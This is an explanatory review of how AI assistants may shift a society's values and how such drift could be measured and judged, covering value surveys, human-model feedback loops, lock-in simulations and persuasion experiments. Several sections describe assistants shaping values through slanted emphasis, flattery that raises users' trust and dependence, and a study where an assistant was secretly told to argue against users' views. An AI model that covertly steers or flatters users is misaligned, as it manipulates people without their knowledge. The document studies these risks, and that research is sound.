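# Detecting and correcting shifts in a society's values caused by its own AI tools

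## What counts as value drift caused by AI assistants

Value drift is a gradual change in a population's values or norms that people did not choose and might reject if they saw how it came about. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and AI governance have begun to ask whether AI assistants could cause such a change, how anyone would notice, and how a society could respond. Assistants here are chat programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which people use for advice, drafting and company. Schools, churches, broadcasters and employers have always changed what people care about. Assistants differ mainly in that a few models talk privately with a very large number of people, so a small tendency in one model can affect many of them at once.

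AI assistants can cause value drift through ordinary conversations. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a person who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay. The person asks an assistant what to consider, and the reply gives points on both sides and leaves the decision open. But a short reply has to leave most things out, and this one might spend four sentences on salary and seniority and one on the partner. If the user then gives career somewhat more weight than they otherwise would have, the assistant has shifted the values behind the decision without recommending anything. A friend could do the same, but friends have different slants that partly cancel out across a population, while nothing cancels the slant of a single widely used model.

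### Values, norms and attitudes

A value is a broad goal, such as security or achievement, that a person treats as important across situations. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory dominates the field, describes values as "trans-situational goals, varying in importance". An attitude is a judgement of a particular thing, such as a job or a city. A norm is a shared expectation about what people do or ought to do, for instance that couples decide together before either takes a job elsewhere. Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values by their generality, since attitudes and norms usually concern specific actions, objects or situations.

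Nearly everyone in the job case cares about both career and partner, so asking whether a person holds a value is seldom useful. The more useful measure is its value priority, meaning its weight relative to the person's other values. Schwartz adds that people rarely notice how their values affect them, except when a decision makes two of those values conflict. Users may therefore fail to report a slow change in their own values.

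A person's general ranking of values changes over years, while the values active in a given judgement respond to whatever has just happened. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the two, and monitoring programmes should too. An exchange that leads someone to give ambition more weight for half an hour is not drift. It may still matter, because the person may accept the job in that half hour, and several years in the new city will then change what they value.

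Endorsed change is a change in values that people accept after learning what caused it and considering the alternatives. A shift that turns up in a survey can't be classified as drift or endorsed change until someone investigates it.

AI safety researchers also worry about a different kind of drift, in which an AI system's own goals change as it learns. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a possible safeguard for future systems with general human-level ability: keep copies of the original and reload it to check whether later versions still hold to its goals. A society has no stored original to reload, only old surveys and texts. A model that is slanted from the start can also shift its users' values steadily in one direction for years, even if its own values never change.

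### Schwartz's circle and the questionnaire built on it

Showing that values have shifted requires a list of values and a way to score them. Earlier psychologists catalogued values, while Schwartz arranged them in a circle in which each value blends into its neighbours. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, but values on opposite sides tend to conflict. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of defying an authority, which serves both self-direction and stimulation but violates conformity. Researchers can divide the circle wherever is convenient. The original theory divided it into ten values and the 2012 version into nineteen, which researchers commonly gather into four groups.

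| Group | Values | Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation, hedonism | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power over people, power over resources | Personal |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, avoiding upsetting others | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Caring for one's own group, being dependable, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance | Social |

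The remaining two values, face (protecting one's public image) and humility, lie on borders between groups. So does hedonism, which belongs to both openness and self-enhancement. The last column separates values that govern how people pursue their own interests from values that govern how they treat others, and the job offer involves both kinds. The division is a little rough. Schwartz and colleagues count personal security as personal, whereas Rahman and colleagues count the whole conservation group as social. Two teams could therefore report "personal focus" and mean slightly different things.

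The usual instrument is the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR). It has 57 items, three for each of 19 values, each describing a person in one sentence. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one: "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how similar the person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The questionnaire never uses the word "values", which helps when respondents have never put theirs into words. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested it on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. It measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most. They caution that comparing average scores between cultures can mislead, though comparing how cultures rank the values is sound.

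Some people give higher ratings overall than others, but someone who gives every portrait a 5 has the same priorities as someone who gives every portrait a 3. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from that person's scores, which leaves the relative importance of each value. The adjusted scores sum to roughly zero, so when one rises, others must fall. A drop in the score for tradition may mean that people care less about tradition, or only that they have come to care more about success. Telling these apart requires looking at the unadjusted ratings too.

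Rahman and colleagues then combine the four groups into a single number for personal against social focus, weighting each group by its number of items in their shortened form:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

For a person with adjusted scores of 0.2 for openness, −0.5 for self-enhancement, −0.1 for conservation and 0.5 for self-transcendence, the personal half is −0.1 and the social half is 0.2. Subtracting the social half from the personal half gives −0.3, a mild lean toward other people. A result of zero would mean the person gives both equal weight.

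Researchers divide a shift by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of answers in the population, so that people who haven't worked with the scale can judge the shift's size. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shifts just after a conversation were 0.31 to 0.43 points relative to a comparison group, or 0.37 to 0.51 SD, so one SD was about 0.84 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.4 SD moves the person in the middle to where the 66th percentile used to be, while a shift of 0.1 SD moves them only to the 54th. That smaller shift is negligible for an individual but less so at the edges of a population. If 10 percent of people scored above some high mark before the shift, nearly 12 percent would score above it afterwards.

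The SD can also change. If assistants make people more alike, later answers will have a smaller SD, and the same shift in points, divided by that smaller SD, will look larger than it would have at the start. Rahman and colleagues used the SD from before anyone in the study had talked to a model. A long-running programme also needs a fixed baseline SD, and it should report any change in the SD as a separate finding.

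### How an assistant can influence what people value

The most obvious way AI assistants can shift values is through open persuasion. For example, a user can see a model's argument for taking a job, dispute it or ask somebody else. Research on AI influence has concentrated on systems like this, which promote a discernible position.

The way an assistant chooses and frames considerations is harder to see. Rahman and colleagues told the models in their study not to recommend an action, advocate any value or settle the dilemma, but users' reported priorities still shifted briefly. A user who reads a balanced-looking list cannot know what a different list would have contained. One conversation also cannot reveal a tendency, because four sentences on salary may be exactly right for that user and still belong to a pattern that is visible only across thousands of replies.

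A third way an assistant could shift values is through its wording. When it drafts the message to the partner, or the letter declining the offer, the user adopts its phrases as their own. Rahman and colleagues cite two reasons from earlier psychology why this could influence the writer's own views: people remember a subject in line with how they described it to others, and they infer their own attitudes partly from what they have done. If the same stock phrases appeared in many people's letters, a population's writing would also become more uniform, whether or not its average opinion moved.

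Agreement with the user may well have the opposite effect, driving people's values apart. Someone who writes "I think I should go, am I being unreasonable?" has revealed which answer they would like. Rahman and colleagues started every conversation with the same fixed question so that the model had no initial lean to agree with, but nobody does that outside the laboratory. A model that strengthens each user's inclination would make ambitious people more ambitious and home-loving people more attached to home. The average could stay the same while the population spread apart, and a programme that tracked only averages would miss the change. If uniform wording pulled people together at the same time, even the spread might appear stable.

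The last route can operate even when the assistant's answers have no slant. An assistant can take the place of the friend, older colleague or priest whom the person would otherwise have asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that most people lack easy access to limitless patience and understanding from other humans, and that AI can readily supply them. Even if the advice is excellent, the partner hears about the job only once the decision has taken shape, and the user gets less practice at asking people. The PVQ-RR does not measure this directly, so measuring it requires separate questions about trust and about dependence, meaning reliance on a tool that a person finds hard to reduce or that has replaced an ability or a relationship.

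### When a change in values is a fault

Most changes in values need no remedy. The glossary entry *value change* from IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, lists education, social practices, personal shocks and pandemics among the ordinary causes. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) builds on an account that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher gave more than fifty years ago, in which societies acquire values, abandon them and redistribute them among their members, with technology as one of the causes. Someone who regards such change as normal, or as the way moral progress usually happens, would expect assistants to change values too, and would find it odd to treat the values of the year before assistants arrived as the correct ones.

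A forum essay, *AI models inherently alter "human values"*, goes further, arguing that no neutral setting exists. Its example is a video recommender designed to respect Gail's existing interests, archery and ukulele covers of game music, and to ignore any interests it creates. Three months later, Gail is competing in archery tournaments and is sick of ukuleles. The recommender has changed Gail's interests by serving them faithfully, and it now serves interests that Gail no longer has. All communication influences people, but the essay's main concern is that a model backed by an institution and by the prestige of science has more influence than any person could. The essay seems right that some influence is unavoidable, which rules out "no influence" as a standard for assistants, but it does not follow that all influence is equally acceptable.

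In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill fears that values will stop changing too soon, and compares society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls the underlying historical claim, that early plasticity gives way to rigidity, contentious. The practical point holds even if that claim is doubtful. A passage in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) shows that MacAskill would rather remove the risk of permanently fixed values altogether than fix good ones. *Persistent Path-Dependence* warns that the power to design new minds could entrench whatever moral norms prevail at the time. An assistant trained on today's opinions and consulted by everybody might entrench current values to a milder degree, and so might a monitoring programme that treated every departure from its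 first survey as damage to repair.

The economist Robin Hanson fears nearly the reverse. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultures stay workable through variety and selection. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours soon replaced any that went wrong. Now, he thinks, a single elite culture sets norms for most of the world, activists change those norms quickly for reasons unrelated to whether they work, and peace and wealth mean that cultures rarely die. Norms can then become dysfunctional without being corrected, and his leading example is falling fertility. AI plays little part in the argument, but if a few models advise everyone, they could reduce variety further. Hanson also distrusts the obvious remedy of having a central power limit competition between values. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his reply to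 MacAskill's book, objects that any power strong enough to do this is itself likely to fix values permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why AI in particular might remove the corrective that Hanson thinks is already failing. Ideas, practices and values spread by being copied, and until now every copy has needed a human host. Practices that helped their hosts therefore tended to spread, and those that ruined their hosts tended to vanish with them. This protected people poorly, but it limited the harm. Once AI systems can write, select and pass on most of a culture's content, a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily, whatever it does to people. Faster change would also give people less time to learn to resist harmful patterns, as they slowly did with spam and online radicalisation. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's closest example is "Sydney", an erratic personality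 of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users made Sydney famous, it entered later training data, and other companies' models then reproduced it with little prompting, though the harm was small. The argument is mostly about the future of AI assistants, and it gives a reason not to assume that a bad shift will correct itself.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, focuses on how people came by their values rather than on which values they end up with. Her abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* holds that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. Someone who gives up meat after a winter of arguing with an assistant about animal farming has changed a value in a way that few would object to. If the same person gives up meat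 because the assistant quietly left it out of every meal plan, the diet is the same, but there is an obvious objection to how the change came about.

### Three tests

These positions disagree about what to fear, but between them they suggest three things to ask about any shift.

The first test is whether the influence was visible, meaning that the people affected could have known it was happening and in which direction it pushed. Open argument passes this test, but selective emphasis usually fails it, even with an on-screen notice that "AI can influence you", because users see only their own conversations. Selective emphasis becomes visible only when somebody publishes what the model does across many conversations.

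The second is whether informed people would endorse the result, which is the test that separates endorsed change from drift. A well-known difficulty is that people judge a change in their values with the values they now have. The new city-dweller is glad to have moved, even though their earlier self might have been appalled. No one can avoid this problem entirely, but it helps to ask people with different amounts of exposure to assistants, and to ask about the cause of the change as well as the outcome. MacAskill, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, favours training assistants to help users reflect on their values rather than to promote a particular moral view. That would make the test easier to pass honestly, although someone still has to decide what good reflection looks like.

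The third is whether the change can be undone with no more effort or sacrifice than people would accept. A change is entrenched once undoing it is impossible or would take very great sacrifice. A reversible change can still be bad, but society has more time to work out whether it is. A hidden shift of doubtful merit that would fade within weeks is therefore less urgent than a popular one that removes the skills or institutions needed to go back.

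Hanson would reasonably find these tests insufficient. A population could see an influence clearly, approve of where it led and keep every means of reversing it, yet still adopt norms that serve it badly. The tests establish whether people remain in charge of what they value, but not whether they are choosing well. To assess that, a programme will have to track how people's lives go as well as what they say they want.

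## How a shift becomes hard to reverse, and how early it must be caught

A shift in values is easier to undo while something outside it has stayed the same, such as people who remember the earlier norm, skills people can still use, or a record of what the public used to think. AI assistants can weaken these faster than most influences do, because companies keep retraining the assistants on what people write and prefer, including any changes that earlier assistants caused.

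### The loop between people and models

The loop begins when a company trains a model on text that people wrote and on their ratings of its answers. Millions of people use the model and pick up some of its emphases and phrases. They then write emails, post comments and rate more answers. The company collects this material as evidence of what people think and want, and trains the next model on it.

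*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this loop from "model collapse", in which models that learn from machine-made text gradually lose information about the human original. A company can fight model collapse by filtering out machine-made text, but filtering does nothing about the loop through people, because that text comes from them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most approaches to aligning AI treat human preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy. A company that works this way can't tell whether its product created a preference or people already had it.

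In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested the first part of the loop with people. Fifty participants briefly saw sets of twelve faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sad on average, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time. A new group chose "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before seeing any of the network's answers. They then repeated the task, making an initial judgement in each trial before the network's answer appeared. By the last block of trials, 61 percent of these initial judgements were "more sad". When the answers shown came from other people instead of the network, the bias did not grow.

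The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point lean toward "sad", it reproduced the 3-point lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it answered "more sad" every time, because when there is no pattern to learn, the best guess is always the slightly more common answer. People also answer questions about values inconsistently, so a narrow majority could in principle become a model's standard reply. But questions about values usually lack a correct answer, unlike the questions about the faces. The researchers also didn't train a second network on answers from the people whom the first had changed, so they didn't test the full feedback loop.

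### Why agreement with today's public can mislead

A simple calculation illustrates how the full loop could affect an audit. Suppose a model and the public start one unit apart on some scale of values. In each round, people move 10 percent of the way toward the model, and the next version of the model moves 10 percent of the way toward people, so the gap shrinks by a fifth.

| Rounds completed | Gap between model and public | Distance people have moved |
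|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

An auditor who compared the current model with the current public would report better agreement every round, and might credit the company with bringing its model into line with public values. But half of the improvement would come from the public's values moving toward the model's.

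The table also shows why it matters to start surveys early. People eventually move 0.5 units, nearly half of that in the first three rounds. A programme that took its first survey after the fifth round could detect at most a third of the total movement. How much of the original gap people cross depends on how fast they move relative to the model. If the model moved only 1 percent of the way each round, people would eventually cross about nine-tenths of the gap.

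A baseline therefore has to be a dated record that nobody updates. For the public, this is the original survey answers, with the exact wording and the date. For a model, it is a saved copy or, if the company won't provide one, the model's recorded answers to a fixed set of questions. Researchers who use an AI model to score answers should keep a copy of that model too, because a newer one may have learned from people who had already changed. Where assistants are already widely used, an older survey made for another purpose may be the best baseline available. Comparing a model with today's public is still worthwhile, but it shows only whether the model represents people as they are now.

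### The Lock-in Hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) asked when the loop between people and language models would become irreversible. They define "lock-in" as a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives dwindle or vanish. They hypothesize that the loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

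The mathematical model describes a group of people estimating an unknown number. Everyone gets a new, noisy measurement each round, and anyone working alone would gradually approach the true value. But people also report their overall belief to an AI adviser, which pools the reports and broadcasts the result. They then combine that broadcast with their own measurements. Both the people and the adviser treat what they receive as independent evidence, although the adviser's answer already contains people's earlier beliefs and their reports contain its earlier answers, so they count the same evidence again every round.

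Lock-in needs both this feedback and enough trust to sustain it. The condition is

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the adviser gives to each person's report, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the adviser. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. The product is the factor by which an old belief grows on each trip from people to the adviser and back. Below 1 the echo dies away and new measurements win. Above 1 the echo grows exponentially while evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group becomes certain of whatever its earliest measurements happened to suggest. In computer runs, groups with a product of 0.9 settled on the truth, and every group with a product of 1.1 settled on a wrong value.

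Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, since with 100 people both weights need only exceed 0.1. Whether it is weak depends on how λ₁ changes as the group grows. If the adviser averages its users, each of 100 people gets a weight of 1/100 and the number of people cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ to exceed 1, so people would have to give the adviser more credence than its own stated confidence warrants. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to scale down their trust as groups get larger. Even a billion users would therefore not put a society over the threshold by number alone. Flattery might raise λ₂. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 experiment in *Science* in which flattering assistants increased users' trust and dependence. Nobody has measured either weight for a real population.

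The idea of an unknown number also fits values poorly, because how much a person should care about career relative to family is not a quantity that people measure with some error. But a population could still become confident in a position that results more from early accidents than from anyone's considered view.

To bring the idea closer to ordinary opinions, the researchers had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play both 100 people and an "authority" they repeatedly consulted. The simulated people held views taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including population decline and whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier. The researchers told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, though it drew its opinions from the group. On all four topics, views became less varied over the rounds, and the group ended near one extreme, at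 about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues propose the loss of variety as an early sign of lock-in because it came before the group reached the extreme.

The set-up makes some of this unsurprising. The instructions required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, and required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance and not to say "it's a complex issue". Requiring an unambiguous stance could by itself push a group to an extreme. The simulation also introduced no new evidence about the topics, so it didn't test whether the beliefs would resist such evidence.

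### The test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then looked for a decline in the variety of concepts in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They removed conversations that looked automated, used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts, and arranged these in a tree that branches from general concepts into specific ones. They counted a set of messages as varied if two concepts drawn from it at random were usually on distant branches. The main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

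The first prediction was that variety in users' messages would fall over time. It fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model. The second was that the trend would bend downward whenever the website switched to a new version of a model. The method tests for a sudden change of slope on the date of the switch, because most other influences change smoothly. On the main measure, the trend bent downward at all three switches that the data could be used to test. Other measures mostly showed the same bend at two of the switches but were ambiguous for the last GPT-3.5-turbo update.

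A further analysis followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for language, time and habits of use. Updates were linked to less variety in all six versions of the analysis, but the link was statistically significant in only two, and the result for the main measure was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

These results only partly support the hypothesis. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks, so the test cannot show that learning from earlier users caused the narrowing. Without that step, there is no loop. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the drops occur. Topics are also a rough stand-in for values, since someone who spends a month asking about one religious festival may not care any less about everything else.

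### Assistants that hold people to their earlier values

People's values can also get stuck when an assistant is too closely personalized to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, simulates 1,000 people who each have a personal assistant. The values that would serve people best under current conditions, called the "environment", drift or occasionally jump. At each step, a person's values shift a little at random and move toward those of their friends, toward the environment as the person learns from experience, and toward the assistant's picture of the person. That picture is a running average of the person's past values, so it is always somewhat out of date.

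Under steady change, people trail the environment by a number of steps equal to

(pull + update rate) / (update rate × learning rate)

where the pull is the assistant's influence on the person, the update rate is how quickly its picture of the person catches up, and the learning rate is how quickly the person adapts unaided. At the paper's default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, people run 40 steps behind. With no pull they would run 20 steps behind, and with a pull of 0.5 they would run 120 steps behind. Yet the gap between person and assistant is 10 steps in all three cases, because it depends only on the update rate and the speed of change. An audit that compared assistants with their users would find the same good match in each society.

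The match also keeps people using the assistant, because people in the model use it more when its values resemble their own, even if those values no longer suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. After a large, sudden change in conditions, a population with a pull of 0.1 recovered fairly quickly, while one with a pull of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

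"Lock-in" is a strong word for this result, because the paper's appendix proves that the basic system always returns to equilibrium eventually. At the default settings, its equations imply that the strongly influenced population would still have been at about 37 percent of its original distance from equilibrium when the run stopped, compared with 6 percent for the other population. Such a slow recovery can still allow plenty of damage if conditions change again in the meantime.

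Raising the update rate from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 40 steps to 24. Real assistants can fail to update quickly enough. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that let their accumulated picture of a user override the user's current request.

Values fixed by the developer, by contrast, pull everyone toward the same point, even people who have no contact with one another. Suppose two groups would do best at +1 and −1, and an assistant gives the developer's neutral position of 0 as much weight as its user's. Under the default settings, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, each halfway between the values that suit it best and a position that suits neither group.

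All of this counts as harm only because the model defines change toward the environment as correct. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that real societies sometimes drift toward worse norms, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that an assistant anchored in the past might then protect people. An assistant that holds people to old values will block changes they need and changes they should resist equally well, so whether it does harm depends on the change. Blocked change also complicates monitoring because it looks like stability. When a survey finds no movement, it may be that nothing has happened, or that assistants have held people's values in place while their circumstances changed.

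### How far the models fit real groups

Experiments that include people do not reliably show the loss of variety seen in the simulations. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), 879 people and GPT-4o rewrote one another's short stories over 25 rounds. Variety fell in networks made up only of AI but rose in mixed networks, which ended up the most varied. People kept the original characters, a man named John and his cat, while the AI dropped them and drifted toward stories about the cosmos, and the mixed networks retained some of both.

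*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern. Human stories started out much more varied than AI ones, but variety fell over successive revisions when only people took part and rose slightly when only AI did. In a third experiment, *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026), mixed networks of people and AI finished less polarised than others and with the most agreement between neighbours, though the results are preliminary. Falling variety can therefore come from ordinary editing or from people settling a disagreement. It is a reason to investigate, but only weak evidence of a loop unless other evidence supports it.

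*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writing in which one shared AI model can drive variety very low, while personalised assistants can preserve it. But Tomašev and colleagues show that personalisation may also tie each person to their own past, so a population could stay as varied as ever while everyone in it stopped changing.

A time step in any of these models could be a day or a year, so they cannot be used to set a deadline for catching a shift. They are more useful for choosing what to measure, including how quickly assistants update, how much users trust them, and how much people still learn from other sources.

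### Routes to entrenchment

A shift can also become harder to reverse because of what people lose or build while it is happening. The best evidence concerns missing alternatives and comes from a study of a social media feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm on for users who had previously had the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, but switching it off for users who already had it produced no comparable effect.

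The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was gone. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain the difference, although the two comparisons involve different people and seven weeks may be too short for views to drift back. Party allegiance did not change in either group, and the University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that deeper political identities may need much longer to shift. A monitoring experiment that only removes the tool can therefore miss an effect the tool has had. It is unknown whether assistants leave behind anything as durable as a list of followed accounts. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, if half of what people learn about the world comes through the assistant, their lag grows from 40 steps to 90.

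Evidence on lost skills is mixed and comes mostly from medicine. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports a study in which doctors working without AI found growths in the bowel in 28.4 percent of examinations before they routinely used AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. The review treats this as an early signal because the study only compared results before and after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use and found no significant loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a decline in individuals. It is also an open question whether AI use weakens skills that support values, such as settling a quarrel without asking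 an assistant what to write.

The idea that a shift becomes harder to reverse once institutions are built around the tool has only theoretical support so far. A school might drop its essay assignments, or an employer might close the office where staff used to seek advice, and going back would then mean rebuilding them. Tomašev and colleagues model a related process in which institutions follow public values. Under the model's default settings, if institutions respond as quickly as people learn, society changes at a third of the speed that outside pressures would produce, compared with half if assistants had no influence.

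None of these studies offers direct evidence about children who grow up with no earlier norm to remember. Tomašev and colleagues keep the same simulated people throughout and say their results apply only within a generation. Still, growing up without the earlier norm could plausibly make a shift harder to reverse. An adult who starts asking an assistant about family quarrels can remember asking an aunt, and may decide to go back. A child who has always asked the assistant has no such memory, and would truthfully tell a survey that their habits hadn't changed. To detect the shift, researchers would need the answers that children of the same age gave to the same questions before assistants arrived.

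## How much AI conversations move values, trust and dependence

A monitoring programme has to decide how small a change to look for and how long a change must last before it matters. Experiments with AI assistants are the best guide, but the reported shifts range from 0.03 to about 2 standard deviations, and some vanished within minutes while others were still there weeks later. Much of this variation comes from what researchers told the assistant to do, whether people would have discussed the subject anyway, and how soon after the conversation the researchers measured the shift.

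### Conversations with no target

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an assistant changes people's value priorities when nobody has told it to. Their 200 American participants wrote advice on three dilemmas from Reddit and filled in a short form of the PVQ-RR after each. The dilemmas concerned the job offer in another city, a teenager under pressure to study law, and a young man about to leave a household that relied on him. Before advising on their second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written account of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third.

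The shift toward personal focus, relative to the readers, ranged from 0.37 SD (Gemini) to 0.51 SD (ChatGPT), and most of it came from self-enhancement. Adjusted scores for self-transcendence fell, but unadjusted ratings hardly changed. Participants rated success more highly without caring noticeably less about others.

By the end of the third task, which took about six minutes, the difference between the people who had talked to a model and the readers had nearly disappeared. About a third of that narrowing came from the readers, whose scores drifted toward personal focus during the session. The people who had talked to a model had not fully returned to their starting scores. With 50 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 SD or more between two groups, so it would have missed a small lasting effect.

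The cause of the shift is also uncertain. Talking took nearly four minutes longer than reading, and the extra time spent thinking about the dilemma may have caused part of the shift. Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three models pushed the same way because commercial models tend to express Western, individualist values, but the experiment did not test this.

Although participants moved in the same direction, they did not detectably converge on the same ranking of values or give more similar advice. Each person borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation, and shared fewer with another person's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. People who had talked to a model did come to differ less from one another in how strongly they ranked some values above others, but only in the last questionnaire, after the average shift had faded. Relative to the readers, this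 spread fell by 39 percent of its original size, though this is a single result from a small sample.

### Conversations meant to change a view

Influence can last longer when a chatbot argues for something. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate the immorality of scenarios such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

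Forty-seven people returned two weeks later. Where the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating had fallen from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was now 6.8. Where it had argued for strictness, as it had with only 26 of them, the average had risen from 3.2 to 4.4 and was now 4.7. The later changes were too small to distinguish from chance, so the study supports the claim that the shifts lasted, but not the abstract's claim that they grew.

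The paper's effect sizes for the two directions range from 0.74 to 1.58 SD just after the conversation and are larger at follow-up. Its overall index, which pools both directions and measures each change relative to the first rating, is only 0.18 SD at first and 0.41 SD after two weeks. Part of the gap arises because scenarios selected for high ratings have a narrow spread of ratings, and dividing by a narrow spread makes a shift look large. Among the people who returned, the half-point move toward leniency is at least 0.8 SD by the paper's calculation, but about 0.4 SD when divided by the wider spread of the control ratings.

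Sorting scenarios by their first rating creates another problem. An unusually high rating tends to be lower the next time even if nobody argues about it, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings toward the middle, persuasion and regression would look alike. The control average would not separate the two, because it mixes high ratings with low ones. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled regression out.

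Even at face value, these are judgements of particular scenarios, not broad values. A student who becomes more lenient about one manager's relative may care about fairness as much as before. Views on how severely to punish the same wrongdoers changed less consistently, which suggests that the influence was limited.

A much larger test also found an effect that lasted for weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 SD among 2,922 people, and 0.10 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. Effects on values can also last for weeks when the influence has a clear target. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise without AI whose effect on people's values was still detectable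 after four weeks.

### Covert argument in ordinary use

In all these experiments, people discussed a subject because researchers asked them to. In their main experiment, Velez and his co-authors instead tested persuasion during ordinary use of an assistant. They built a chat service with web search and voice, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. They secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and people in one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

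Covert argument moved views by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), and the open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, that would be a shift of about 1 percentage point from covert argument and 21 from the open conversation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the covert effect runs from almost exactly zero to 0.07 SD. In the weekly surveys, there was no detectable effect in any single week and no clear growth over time.

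The assistant rarely had a chance to argue about basic income. After five weeks, the subject had come up in conversations with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested topics on the home page. Even so, basic income never came up for 40 percent of the group, and it came up in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

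The covert argument had a small effect only partly because it came up rarely. Velez and colleagues estimate that it shifted the views of people who heard it because of their assignment by 0.068 SD, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for the argument later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. A passing remark is also a weaker argument than a sustained discussion, and the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

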